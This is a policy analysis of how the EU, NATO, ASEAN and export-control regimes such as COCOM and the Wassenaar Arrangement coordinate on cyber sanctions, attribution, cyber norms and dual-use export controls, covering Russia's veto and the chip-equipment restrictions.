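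*Right Thoughts Right Words Right Actions* (2024), a study of how the EU used the toolbox between 2017 and 2023, describes a tension between strengthening joint capacities and leaving national powers untouched. The 2023 revision of the toolbox did not change those powers, but governments have used them together more often.

The wording of the EU's statements shows the change. In 2024, when Germany and Czechia blamed the Russia-controlled group APT28 for a cyber campaign, the European Union's *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the EU* condemned the campaign and referred to both countries' findings. In May 2025, Czechia publicly blamed a group associated with China's Ministry of State Security for an attack on the Czech foreign ministry. The EU's *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union* (2025), issued the same day and published by Iceland's Ministry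 for Foreign Affairs, expressed solidarity but presented the finding as Czechia's own.

In the EEAS's *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union* of 13 July 2026, the EU went further and declared in its own name that the 16th Centre of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) controlled several hacking groups. It blamed the centre for spying on governments and sabotaging Polish power plants. France published its own findings the same day, and the French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* describes the EU's attribution as made for all 27 member states. The rule that attribution is national therefore allows a collective attribution if every government consents, and a government that refuses consent does not thereby block sanctions.

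On the same day, the Council sanctioned nine people and four organisations in its largest cyber package so far, which was also the first it adopted in parallel with Britain, according to the EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026). The Council put eight of the people and all four organisations on its cyber sanctions list (Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, *Cyber-Attacks Regime*, 2026).

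| Date | People on the cyber list | Organisations on the cyber list |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 6 | 3 |
| May 2026 | 19 | 7 |
| July 2026 | 27 | 11 |
| November 2026 | 27 | 12 |

In November, the EU sanctioned NoName057(16), a pro-Russian hacker group that has claimed attacks on government bodies and critical infrastructure in Ukraine, the United States and the EU, according to EconoTimes' *EU Sanctions Moscow Political Technology Firm and Pro-Russian Hacker Group* (2026).

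Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027* reports that the current listings run until 18 May 2027 and the legal framework until 18 May 2028. Ministers once insisted on a one-year limit for the framework. They now extend it for longer but still review the listed names every twelve months. Eight non-EU countries, including Albania and Bosnia and Herzegovina, have said they will follow the renewed sanctions, according to The Brussels Times' *8 non-EU countries align with EU cyber-sanctions* (2026).

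### The 5G toolbox: shared assessment, national choice

Governments dealt differently with the companies that build their mobile networks. They worried that a supplier such as China's Huawei might have to help its home government spy on a 5G network or disrupt it. In 2019 each member state assessed the risks to its own networks, and in October the national authorities, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency combined the results in a joint assessment. They warned of suppliers that a foreign government could pressure, but named no company or country.

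In January 2020 EU governments agreed on the 5G toolbox, which recommended measures such as assessing how risky each supplier is, keeping high-risk suppliers out of sensitive parts of the network such as its core, and stopping operators from depending on a single supplier. The joint assessment gave all governments the same account of the problem, which they often lack when they discuss a cyberattack. But governments did not have to follow the toolbox. By June 2023 the Commission counted only ten of the 27 that had restricted or excluded high-risk suppliers, although by then it openly described Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, as riskier than their competitors. Germany, whose operators used a great deal of Huawei equipment, agreed on a timetable with them only in 2024. They have until the end of 2026 to remove critical Chinese components from the core of their networks and until the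 end of 2029 to replace critical management software elsewhere.

Uneven use matters more here than for diplomatic statements. Mobile networks connect across borders and many companies work in several member states, so one country's weak network can expose others.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed to make the restrictions binding by revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Mobile operators would have to remove high-risk suppliers' key components within 36 months after the EU publishes a list of those suppliers. The proposal is ordinary legislation, so no single government can veto it. Governments can still object that it intrudes on national security, which the EU treaty leaves to each member state. Until a binding rule applies, each government decides how much of the toolbox to use.

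### Should a majority decide on sanctions?

*Attribution* argues for majority voting because the veto and the mixture of national voices weaken the signal that sanctions send. One government can delay a listing or water it down, so attackers see a late and half-hearted response. The EEAS has also supported majority voting.

Ministers might not need to change the treaty to add names to the existing sanctions list without unanimity, since doing so arguably counts as implementing a decision already in force. The immediate obstacle is Article 6 of the 2019 decision, in which they chose to require unanimity. They could amend it only if they all agreed.

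The sovereignty argument for the veto is stronger for cyberattacks than for most foreign policy. If a few states hold the intelligence and need not share it, an outvoted government would have to enforce sanctions based on evidence it might never have seen. It could also face retaliation from a state it had chosen not to accuse. The veto over each name on the sanctions list was part of what made the 2019 law acceptable, and removing it would change the terms for governments like Italy's after they had agreed to them. None of the 204 statements that Mentz collected proposed giving up the veto, including those from the governments keenest on joint action.

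The record suggests that the veto is not the main cause of delay. In the five SWP cases, much of the time went on forensic work, intelligence and legal proof, which majority voting would not speed up. Only six governments spoke up for the sanctions on Russia, and outvoting the reluctant ones would not have raised that number. The strongest objection is that the veto's effects are hard to see in the record, because a government that expects a refusal may never propose a name for the sanctions list. Still, majority voting without shared evidence would mostly require less informed states to trust better informed ones. Common standards of evidence would help more, and would also make majority voting easier to accept later.

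### Do the sanctions deter anyone?

The 2019 decision rests on the claim that signalling the likely consequences of a joint response influences potential attackers, but no evidence so far establishes this. *Attribution* does not try to measure the effect on the targets, and it doubts that travel bans and frozen accounts are more than symbolic. Mentz concluded that the effect can be neither confirmed nor denied, partly because sanctions have generally come years after the attacks.

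The sanctions have not been enough to stop the attacks. In July 2026, six years after the first listings, the EEAS statement described FSB activity of "growing severity". This does not prove that the sanctions failed, since nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without them.

Some targets, such as an intelligence officer in Moscow with no money in the EU and no plans to visit, lose very little from sanctions. A company that sells hacking services may lose more, because it needs customers, banks and suppliers. The EU has recently sanctioned several such companies from Russia, China and Iran, but it is unclear whether this has reduced their business.

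SWP's *The Attribution Dividend* argues that sanctions are largely exhausted as a tool because of the wider confrontation with the main threat actors. It recommends that governments focus on making attacks harder and more expensive to carry out. If they investigate together and publish what they find about an attacker's methods, potential victims can block those methods, whether or not the attacker fears punishment.

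## How did NATO and ASEAN agree on cyber conduct without binding their members?

NATO allies have had a joint position on cyberattacks since 2014 and ASEAN governments since 2018, but neither group has anything like the EU's sanctions law. NATO's leaders agreed that a cyberattack could trigger collective defence, without saying how severe the attack would have to be. ASEAN's ministers accepted eleven voluntary norms that a United Nations (UN) expert group had written. Every member, including those with little cyber capacity, joined its organisation's agreement and kept the right to decide how to respond to an attack.

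### From Wales to Brussels

Under Article 5 of NATO's treaty, an armed attack on one ally counts as an attack on all, and each ally must respond with "such action as it deems necessary". The allies wrote this in 1949 with armies, ships and aircraft in mind. In 2007 computer attacks disrupted banks and telecommunications in Estonia, a NATO member, and in 2008 similar attacks hit Georgia, a non-member. Sanger (2014), in *NATO Set to Ratify Pledge on Joint Defense*, named Russia as the suspect in both cases and the most obvious target of the policy the allies were about to adopt.

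NATO's 28 leaders adopted the *Wales Summit Declaration* in September 2014. They affirmed that cyber defence is part of "NATO's core task of collective defence" and that a cyberattack could harm a modern society as much as a conventional one. They did not define a threshold for invoking Article 5, leaving the North Atlantic Council to decide "on a case-by-case basis" whether an attack called for it. They also limited NATO's role to defending its own networks, while each ally remained responsible for the networks in its own country.

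At the Warsaw summit in July 2016, the allies recognised cyberspace as a domain of operations, so commanders had to plan and train for it as they did for land, sea and air. The allies also promised, in a Cyber Defence Pledge, to strengthen their national defences. In 2018 they agreed to set up a Cyberspace Operations Centre in the military command structure and to let NATO draw on national cyber capabilities, according to NATO's *Cyber defence*.

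By 2021 the allies' main problem was a stream of smaller attacks, none of which came close to an act of war. Criminals were locking hospitals and pipelines out of their computers, and foreign intelligence services were stealing data on a large scale. In NATO's *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021), the 30 allies' leaders recognised that the combined impact of significant malicious activities "might, in certain circumstances, be considered as amounting to an armed attack". A long campaign could therefore count even if no single incident would. The leaders added that they need not respond by cyber means, so an attack on a power grid could lead to sanctions or a military response. They again left the Council to decide case by case whether to invoke Article 5.

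### What the vague threshold bought, and what it cost

NATO officials defended the missing threshold as deliberate. Sorin Ducaru, then a senior NATO official, argued that Article 5 was "never designed to be triggered by a certain threshold" for any kind of attack, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO Hews to Strategic Ambiguity on Cyber Deterrence* (2014). He noted that the allies had invoked the article only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which the treaty's founders had never imagined. A fixed definition would probably have excluded those attacks.

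The vague wording let governments agree even though they would have set the threshold in different places. Suppose one ally would treat a day-long national blackout as an armed attack and another would do so only if people died. Since NATO decides by consensus, a written threshold would have to require deaths to satisfy the second ally. Attackers would then know that they could black out a country for a day without facing Article 5 if no one died. Both allies could sign the Wales wording, and an attacker had to guess where the threshold was. A NATO spokesperson at the summit suggested that this ambiguity could itself deter attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *Nato Summit 2014* (2014).

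The allies had postponed their disagreement, however, and would have to settle it during a crisis, with incomplete evidence and perhaps within days. Any one of them could then refuse. The National Interest's *Would NATO Go to War Over a Cyberattack?* criticises the allies for concentrating on the principle and neglecting what it would mean in practice. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that invoking Article 5 requires consensus but no joint attribution, so the allies would not have to agree publicly on the culprit first. It is still hard to see how they could agree on a response without agreeing, at least privately, on its target.

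The victim also cannot be sure of support. In 2022 Iranian hackers shut down Albanian government websites and online services. The Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, considered asking the allies to invoke Article 5, but decided not to and cut diplomatic relations with Iran instead. If a small ally asks and the others refuse, future attackers learn that the alliance may not respond.

NATO has usually responded to attacks below the threshold with a statement. After hackers broke into Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, NATO only "acknowledged" that Canada, Britain and the United States, among others, had blamed China. The allies have been more direct about Russia. In July 2025 NATO promised to "counter, constrain, and contest" malicious Russian activity, and in July 2026 it strongly condemned that activity as a threat to the allies' security. Even then, NATO imposed no penalty of its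 own and only took note of the sanctions Britain and the EU had announced.

We cannot tell from this record whether ambiguity has deterred more serious attacks. No cyberattack on an ally has done damage on the scale of a conventional war, but that could be because the policy works or because no attacker wanted to go that far. The drawback is easier to see, since attackers have carried on below the threshold and the 2021 wording on cumulative attacks has not yet led the allies to treat any campaign as an armed attack.

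### Lending cyber capabilities without giving up command

In wartime, allies place national tanks and aircraft under NATO commanders, but they have not done the same with offensive cyber capabilities. In 2014 NATO did not even have clear information about the cyber weapons of members such as the United States and Britain, according to Silicon UK's *NATO Set To Ratify Cyber-Defence Declaration*.

The allies have practical reasons for secrecy. A cyber weapon usually depends on a flaw in the target's software that the defender does not know about. Once an ally uses the weapon, the enemy can copy it and will eventually fix the flaw, after which the weapon may no longer be useful. *Sharing Cyber Capabilities within the Alliance*, from JAPCC, a military research centre that works for NATO, gives these as reasons why members hesitate to share.

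The allies' solution is Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies, or SCEPVA. A NATO commander might, for example, want an enemy's air defence radars to fail for an hour while aircraft pass. The commander requests that result, which military planners call an "effect". An ally that has the means may volunteer, and its own cyber forces then plan and carry out the operation under national command. The commander does not control how they do it. Major General Wolfgang Renner, a German officer, said in Breaking Defense's *NATO To 'Integrate' Offensive Cyber By Members* (2018) that NATO itself "will not perform offensive cyberspace operations".

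David Bailey, a lawyer for the United States Army's cyber command, welcomed the idea but warned that the NATO commander would not control the effects, according to Defense News' *Here are the problems offensive cyber poses for NATO* (2019). If the volunteering ally changes its mind or needs another week, the commander has to change the plan. The other allies must either learn more about the operation than the volunteer wants to reveal, or accept it without being able to judge whether it is lawful, will work, or might interfere with their own operations.

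C2COE's *Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026), a paper from a NATO-accredited centre on military command, defends the arrangement as a realistic adaptation to national control of cyber capabilities. That seems right but incomplete. Without SCEPVA, NATO would probably have had no offensive cyber help at all, rather than a cyber force of its own. In July 2026 the allies announced that they had strengthened the scheme's framework, but each contribution remains voluntary, so a commander cannot safely build a plan that depends on one.

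### Eleven norms and a breakdown at the UN

ASEAN took its rules from the UN. Between 2004 and 2017 the UN convened five groups of governmental experts on cyber security, each with members from a limited number of countries. The group that met in 2014 and 2015 agreed on eleven voluntary norms, and the General Assembly, to which all UN members belong, endorsed them by consensus in 2015. Diplomats call them norms 13(a) to 13(k), after their paragraph numbers in the group's report.

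| Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Cooperate to make the use of digital technology more stable and secure |
| (b) | Consider all relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to attribute |
| (c) | Not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means |
| (d) | Consider how best to cooperate against criminal and terrorist use |
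| (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
| (f) | Not damage another state's critical infrastructure in breach of international law |
| (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| (h) | Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack |
| (i) | Take reasonable steps to keep supply chains secure |
| (j) | Encourage people to report software flaws responsibly |
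| (k) | Not harm other states' emergency response teams, or use their own to attack |

The next group was supposed to work out how states should apply these norms, but it broke up in 2017 without a report. *Next Steps for Cyber Norms in ASEAN* (2018), Benjamin Ang's commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, traces the failure to a disagreement about what cyberspace is. The United States, Japan and Singapore took it to mean hardware and software, while China and Russia also included what people say online, which they wanted governments to control. Other accounts put more weight on a dispute over military force. Cuba's expert publicly rejected draft text on how the law of self-defence and the laws of war apply online, saying it would legitimise treating cyberspace as a battlefield.

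The norms survived this breakdown because the General Assembly's endorsement still stood. But for the moment no UN body was working on them, and other organisations were proposing their own lists.

### Why ten ministers accepted a list they had not written

In April 2018 ASEAN's leaders affirmed that the group needed "a united voice" in international talks on cyber security, and instructed their ministers to identify "a concrete list" of voluntary norms, taking the UN report of 2015 as a reference. That September the ministers met in Singapore and agreed to subscribe "in-principle" to all eleven norms in the UN report, according to the chairman's statement (ASEAN, 2018). They also agreed to help members build the capacity to put the norms into practice. ASEAN was the first regional organisation to accept all eleven.

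Only two of ASEAN's ten members, Malaysia and Indonesia, had ever sat in the UN expert groups, and only Malaysia was in the group that produced the norms, as the Malaysian analyst Elina Noor notes in The Diplomat's *ASEAN Takes a Bold Cybersecurity Step* (2018). Two years before the ministers' meeting, governments in the region had hardly discussed the subject. They cared about cybercrime and online content, and on international security they worried mostly about terrorists' use of the internet.

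Noor gives much of the credit to Singapore, which had never been in the UN groups. It chaired ASEAN in 2018 and hosted and chaired the ministers' meeting. Since 2016 it had also paid for a programme that trained officials from across the region in cyber policy, law and technical work. So when a minister from a country with no cyber agency was asked to accept the norms, some of that country's officials had already studied them, and more training was promised. The training worked somewhat like the side payments in the five-state example, although Singapore offered it before the vote and did not make it conditional.

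Malaysia contributed in 2018 mainly through its seat in the UN group, which meant that one ASEAN government had already accepted the text line by line. Malaysia now also coordinates the taskforce that oversees ASEAN's regional computer emergency response team (CERT) in Singapore, according to the ministers' statement from ASEAN (2025). National teams use the CERT to exchange warnings about attacks.

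By taking a finished list, the ministers also avoided a negotiation. Ang argues that members with such different resources and priorities could not have coped with an ever-growing set of norms. Changing one norm would have invited changes to the other ten and, in Fearon's terms, a fight over which of several possible deals to adopt. The UN text was also acceptable to governments friendly with either Washington or Beijing, since both capitals had already endorsed it.

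The weakness of the commitment helped most. Noor observes that governments can interpret voluntary norms to suit their own circumstances. Her example is the human rights norm, which is hard to reconcile with how several members control online speech. None of them had to change a law to agree. The agreement was very shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues, which is probably why it took ASEAN months instead of years.

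### One norm, step by step

A government that accepts a norm in principle may not know what to do next. ASEAN finished a practical guide in late 2024, with help from two UN bodies, and published it in 2025. For each of the eleven norms, it lists steps under five headings (policy, operational, technical, legal and diplomacy), along with suggested agencies to take them and training that might help. Governments need not take every step and can choose those that suit their priorities and means.

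Norm 13(c), on the misuse of a state's territory, shows how this works. The policy steps are for a government to decide its position on misuse and plan how to detect and interrupt it. The operational steps are to appoint a national CERT, monitor threats and open channels through which other countries can contact the government. The technical steps cover the equipment and staff for this work. The legal steps are to train officials in "due diligence", the idea that a state should take reasonable care to stop harm coming from its territory, and to give the police power to arrest attackers within its borders. The diplomatic steps are mostly meetings with other governments. For a country starting from nothing, the training column lists courses, joint drills and visits to more experienced countries.

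The operational steps also include a procedure for incidents. Suppose someone uses servers in country B to attack a hospital in country A. A notifies B, and B acknowledges receiving the message. Under the checklist, this does not mean B agrees with it. B should then make "every reasonable effort" to help establish whether anyone has committed an internationally wrongful act.

Because a government can acknowledge a message without accepting blame, two governments can start talking before either has admitted anything. The EU used a similar device when it separated sanctions from attribution. But if B never replies, or replies and does nothing, A can only complain under the procedure.

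### The scam centres

Scam centres are the hardest test of the norms so far. Criminal groups in Cambodia, Myanmar, the Philippines and other parts of the region run compounds where workers defraud people around the world online. The groups lured many of these workers with false job offers, and some groups have threatened or tortured those who tried to leave. ABC News' *Southeast Asian leaders, with US and Chinese counterparts, will renew alarm* (2026) reports that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated the losses from scams at between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025.

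A government hosting such a compound could argue that norm 13(c) does not apply. The norm covers "internationally wrongful acts", which in law are normally acts of states rather than frauds by private gangs, and it applies only where a state "knowingly" allows the misuse. Under the norm on crime, 13(d), governments need only consider how best to cooperate. But the checklist's steps for 13(c), such as giving the police power to arrest attackers, are the ones a host country would need to take. ASEAN's leaders also had crime in mind in 2018, when they told ministers to encourage cooperation against "the criminal or terrorist use of cyberspace". It is therefore fair to ask what the norms have changed.

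ASEAN has responded with more texts and meetings. Members adopted a declaration on cybercrime and online scams, and in 2026 noted progress in carrying it out, according to VietnamPlus' *ASEAN enhances fight against cybercrime, online scams*. In June 2026 immigration officials met in Cambodia and promised more training and intelligence sharing, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *ASEAN, Partners Unite to Crush Online Scam Networks in Regional Crackdown* (2026). In November ASEAN's leaders and their partners, including the United States and China, prepared a joint statement expressing "grave concern". The draft listed corruption among the causes and called for closer cooperation in dismantling scam centres, without explaining how.

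Individual governments have taken stronger measures. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, internet and fuel supplies to border areas of Myanmar where scam centres operated. That October the United States and Britain sanctioned the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate they accused of running scam compounds. Neither measure relied on ASEAN's norms.

Some members also work together outside ASEAN's institutions. The Singapore police proposed FRONTIER+, a network through which police forces share intelligence, run joint operations, and trace and freeze stolen money across borders. Six of the eleven ASEAN members take part, according to Xinhua's *Singapore proposes ASEAN initiatives to strengthen fight against scams* (2026). Officials can check whether money has been frozen, as they can check the tankers' ballast tanks, and freezing it costs the criminals directly. But scammers can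 move their compounds and accounts to a country that has not joined, so the network's usefulness depends on whether the states that host them are members.

### Adding consequences by stages

In August 2026, Gatra Priyandita, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, proposed a way to make the norms matter. In *After the Checklist*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, he calls the checklist a real achievement but points out that ASEAN has no shared process for deciding when a state has broken a norm or how to respond. He also worries that governments will turn the checklist into a yearly box-ticking exercise.

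He proposes building up collective attribution slowly. Members would begin by pooling threat intelligence and forensic skills and agreeing on a common standard of evidence, which would be useful even if they never blamed anyone together. They would then practise making joint findings in private, on criminals and on hackers working for others, before attributing an attack to a state. Two or a few willing members could start without the rest. Once they knew who was responsible, they could choose from responses agreed in advance, such as private protests, joint statements and coordinated criminal charges, without ASEAN as a whole having to act.

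Priyandita accepts that it is unrealistic for now to expect ASEAN members to jointly blame a state in public. They avoid naming and shaming and do not interfere in one another's affairs, and their relations with the country most often suspected of hacking in the region differ too much. Even Singapore, which has become more willing to attribute attacks, avoids naming states.

The plan's order makes sense. The EU's experience supports starting with evidence, since a shortage of shared evidence slowed its sanctions more than the veto did. The plan's assumption that criminals are the politically easy target is weaker. The region's largest criminal operations are in ASEAN member states, so a joint finding about who runs a compound in Cambodia is also a finding about what the Cambodian government has failed to stop. Non-interference is almost as much of an obstacle here as it would be with a foreign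 power. A willing group could still begin with gangs whose host government wants help, and leave the others until its record is harder to dismiss.

Singapore, which takes over ASEAN's chair in 2027, has proposed a more modest next step, a voluntary code of practice under which online platforms would verify accounts and promptly report scams to the authorities. Each member could adapt the code.

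## How do rival exporters agree on what not to sell?

A country that refuses to sell a dangerous machine may lose the order to a neighbour, and the buyer gets the machine anyway. Governments have tried to solve this by agreeing on control lists, which name items that need an export licence. Many are dual-use items, meaning goods, programs or technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as a machine tool that shapes ship propellers.

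### The sale that goes to someone else

Suppose only two countries, A and B, make a machine, and a hostile government wants to buy one. The sale would earn the seller 20, but the machine would do 15 worth of harm to both A's and B's security, whoever sold it. If both countries are willing to sell, each has an even chance of getting the order and so earns 10 on average.

| | B refuses | B is willing to sell |
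|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A 0, B 0 | A −15, B 5 |
| A is willing to sell | A 5, B −15 | A −5, B −5 |

A does better by selling, whether or not B sells, and the same is true of B. Both therefore offer the machine and end up at −5, although both would be at 0 if they had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a joint rule can solve it if each country can see whether the other is following the rule.

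If the harm is 30, each country would refuse to sell as long as it was sure the other would too, so they only need to reassure each other. If the harm is 5, both profit from selling and neither wants a rule. Negotiations are hardest when one country puts the harm at 30 and the other puts it at 5, because the second has no reason to refuse the sale unless the first offers it a side payment or threatens it.

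### COCOM and the Toshiba machines

The Western allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union and its allies. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO ally except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. COCOM had no treaty or charter, and its staff of about 30 worked in an annex of the American embassy in Paris, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI. Any member could veto a change to the lists of controlled goods. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country also needed the others' approval, so no member could openly take a sale that another had given up.

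The United States gave its allies a reason to accept the trade they lost by joining COCOM. A 1951 law threatened to end American aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. This pressure worked less well when an ally valued a market more than Washington did. For several years COCOM members restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. Britain, wanting the trade, dropped the stricter list in 1957, and most of the others soon did the same.

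The best-known breach involved companies from two member countries, Japan and Norway. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled machines for milling ship propellers, and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the controls. The export papers described simpler machines that did not need COCOM's approval. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to find, but analysts disagreed about how much these machines contributed, since Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived.

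In 1985, an employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the sale reported it to COCOM. Japanese officials at first accepted the companies' denials, and the case became public only in 1987, after American pressure. Japan then prosecuted Toshiba Machine and toughened its export law, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. In 1988 the United States Congress barred both parent companies from federal contracts for three years. COCOM could not impose penalties. It relied on national officials to check their own exporters' paperwork, and the punishment companies feared most was losing American customers.

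COCOM closed on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The American and Russian presidents had already agreed to remove obstacles to Russia buying high technology, and Russia became a founding member of the new organisation that COCOM's members set up.

### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The new organisation, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is named after the Dutch town where governments negotiated it. It has 42 members, including the United States, Russia, Ukraine, India, Japan and every EU state except Cyprus. China has never applied to join, according to a diplomatic source cited in *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a 2026 article in The Star.

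Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement maintain two control lists, one for conventional arms and one for dual-use items in fields such as electronics, lasers, navigation and computers. National experts discuss proposals during the year, and the plenary, which normally meets each December, adopts changes by consensus. Adding a new technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Members can also remove an item when it becomes widely available elsewhere, because controlling it then loses their companies sales without improving security.

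Each government then writes the list into its own law and decides on each licence itself. The arrangement is voluntary, and unlike COCOM it gives no member a veto over another's exports. Members exchange information about sales and refusals. If one of them approves a dual-use sale that another refused in the previous three years, it must notify the rest afterwards, normally within 60 days.

Members also disagree about whom the controls are meant to stop. William Reinsch, then the American official in charge of export controls, told a Senate hearing in 2000 that for the most advanced industrial economies in the arrangement, "China is an important market, not a threat". In the example above, this would be like Washington putting the harm at 30 and some of its allies putting it at 5.

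### What Russia can and cannot block

Every addition to the lists requires consensus, so Russia can veto any of them, and it has used that power since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the members could not agree on quantum computers, which may one day break widely used codes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) attributes the small number of changes that year to difficulty reaching agreement "as a result of the behaviour of Russia".

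The other members cannot expel Russia, because the arrangement has no procedure for it and creating one would need Russia's consent. Reinsch and his CSIS co-author, Altynay Junusova, add that trying to expel it could drive out other members too. A new organisation without Russia would avoid its veto, but many countries refer to the Wassenaar lists in their own laws, and some European governments worry that a new club would look like an alliance against China.

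The arrangement still functions on subjects where nobody objects. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the plenary in December 2025 updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights, which had lost their military importance. Members also kept exchanging information about arms transfers. The chair listed no change on quantum computers or on the machines that make advanced chips.

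Russia's veto keeps the old Wassenaar lists in place, just as the unanimity rule kept the old farm policy in place in Scharpf's account of the European Community. But the lists are a minimum, and any member may control more items. The other 41 members can therefore each adopt the text that Russia blocked. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that a growing number of states and the EU did this with items that members had already proposed and discussed in Vienna.

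### Matching national controls

In 2024 governments began adding the blocked items to their national lists. CSIS records measures on quantum computing, chips or both by France in February, Britain in March, Canada in June, Italy in July, and Japan, the Netherlands and the United States in September. Each government needed only its own approval. The years of technical talks in Vienna helped because officials already had similar definitions to copy.

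This method is plurilateral, meaning that willing states agree among themselves outside a body that includes all the parties concerned. It works quickly, but the lists differ in wording and coverage, so exporters have to check several versions of the same rule, which is a particular burden for small companies.

### A licence exception for countries that match

The United States gave other governments a reason to copy its export controls. On 5 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) announced a worldwide licence requirement for exports of quantum computers and their parts, advanced chipmaking equipment, metal 3D printers, and the technology for a new type of transistor called gate-all-around. A country that adopts equivalent controls on an item can then receive it from the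 United States without a licence.

The US decides item by item which countries qualify for its license exception, and publishes the list in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). By 2 December 2024, it had accepted 14 countries for at least one item.

| Item | Foreign countries eligible by December 2024 |
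|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 14 |
| Gate-all-around transistor technology | 13 |
| Metal 3D printers | 5: Britain, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway |

Germany, home to several leading makers of metal 3D printers, was missing from the last row. South Korea, a Wassenaar member and one of the world's largest chip producers, did not qualify for anything.

Under the same rule, American officials presume they will approve licences for close partners and refuse them for China and Russia, according to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*. Matching the controls therefore mainly saves a partner's companies time and paperwork. This is probably enough for a government that already wants the controls, but too little for one that expects to lose large sales. CSIS also warns that if partners do not adopt equivalent rules,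 Washington may go back to applying its own rules abroad.

### How the EU wrote the blocked items into law

National lists create a problem inside the EU, where goods move freely between member states. An exporter in a country that controls an item could send it to a member state that does not, and ship it out of the EU from there. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* reports that Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, made this argument for a single list in May 2024, when ministers asked for further work on a law that would let the EU adopt controls blocked by Russia.

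The EU already had a binding common list, Annex I to Regulation 2021/821. The Commission may update it without a new law, but only to reflect commitments that governments have accepted in international export control bodies or treaties. In earlier years, updating the list meant copying what those bodies had agreed.

On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these as commitments it could write into the annex, even though Russia had kept the items off the Wassenaar list. It sent the documents to the European Parliament and the Council on 5 June and adopted the update on 8 September. Parliament and the Council then each had two months to block it. Neither objected, and the rules took effect on 15 November.

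The blocked items have their own numbers, known as the "500 series", according to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells. They include quantum computers, certain lithography and etching equipment for chips, and 3D printers. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon wafers, and etching machines cut the pattern into the material. The Netherlands then removed items from its national list that the EU list already covered. National authorities still decide on individual licences, so two member states can treat similar applications differently.

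The legal basis can be disputed. A company denied a licence could argue that a state did not accept a commitment "as a member" of the Wassenaar Arrangement if the members never adopted it. The Commission says governments can make such commitments before the arrangement lists the item.

| Route | Who had to consent |
|---|---|
| Wassenaar list | All 42 members, including Russia |
| National controls in 2024 | Each government, for its own exporters |
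| American licence exception | The United States, plus each country that chose to match its controls |
| EU list in 2025 | All 27 governments accepted the commitments; the Commission adopted the update; Parliament and the Council did not object |

The EU therefore still required unanimity at the first stage, but among a smaller group of countries. Cyprus, Hungary or any other member could have held up the May commitment, but none of them had Russia's reasons for doing so. The final stage resembles NATO's silence procedure.

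### The chip-equipment bargain

A few firms in three countries make most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography. The main Japanese suppliers include Tokyo Electron and Nikon, and the main American ones include Applied Materials and Lam Research. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of such equipment to China, partly to slow Chinese military development. If it acted alone, Dutch and Japanese firms could take over the sales that American firms gave up. Lawyers writing for JD Supra, a legal news site, judged that American controls could set China's chip industry back by a decade, but that help from Japan and the Netherlands might let it recover within a couple of years.

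After months of talks, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in January 2023, according to TechHQ's *Chip war* (2023). They did not publish a text. The United States feared hurting its own firms without achieving anything. The Dutch government risked losing some of ASML's business in China and its own freedom to decide export policy. Japan's toolmakers also sold heavily in China, and its manufacturers depended on Chinese minerals that Beijing could withhold.

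On 8 March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament that the Netherlands would introduce its own licence requirement. The stated aims were to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable military uses, prevent long-term strategic dependence and maintain Dutch technological leadership, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced export controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment*. Reuters reported in the South China Morning Post that the policy was not expected to name China. The omission let the government present the measure as a general security rule. Japan introduced its own controls that July, also without naming China, and the Dutch requirement took effect on 1 September.

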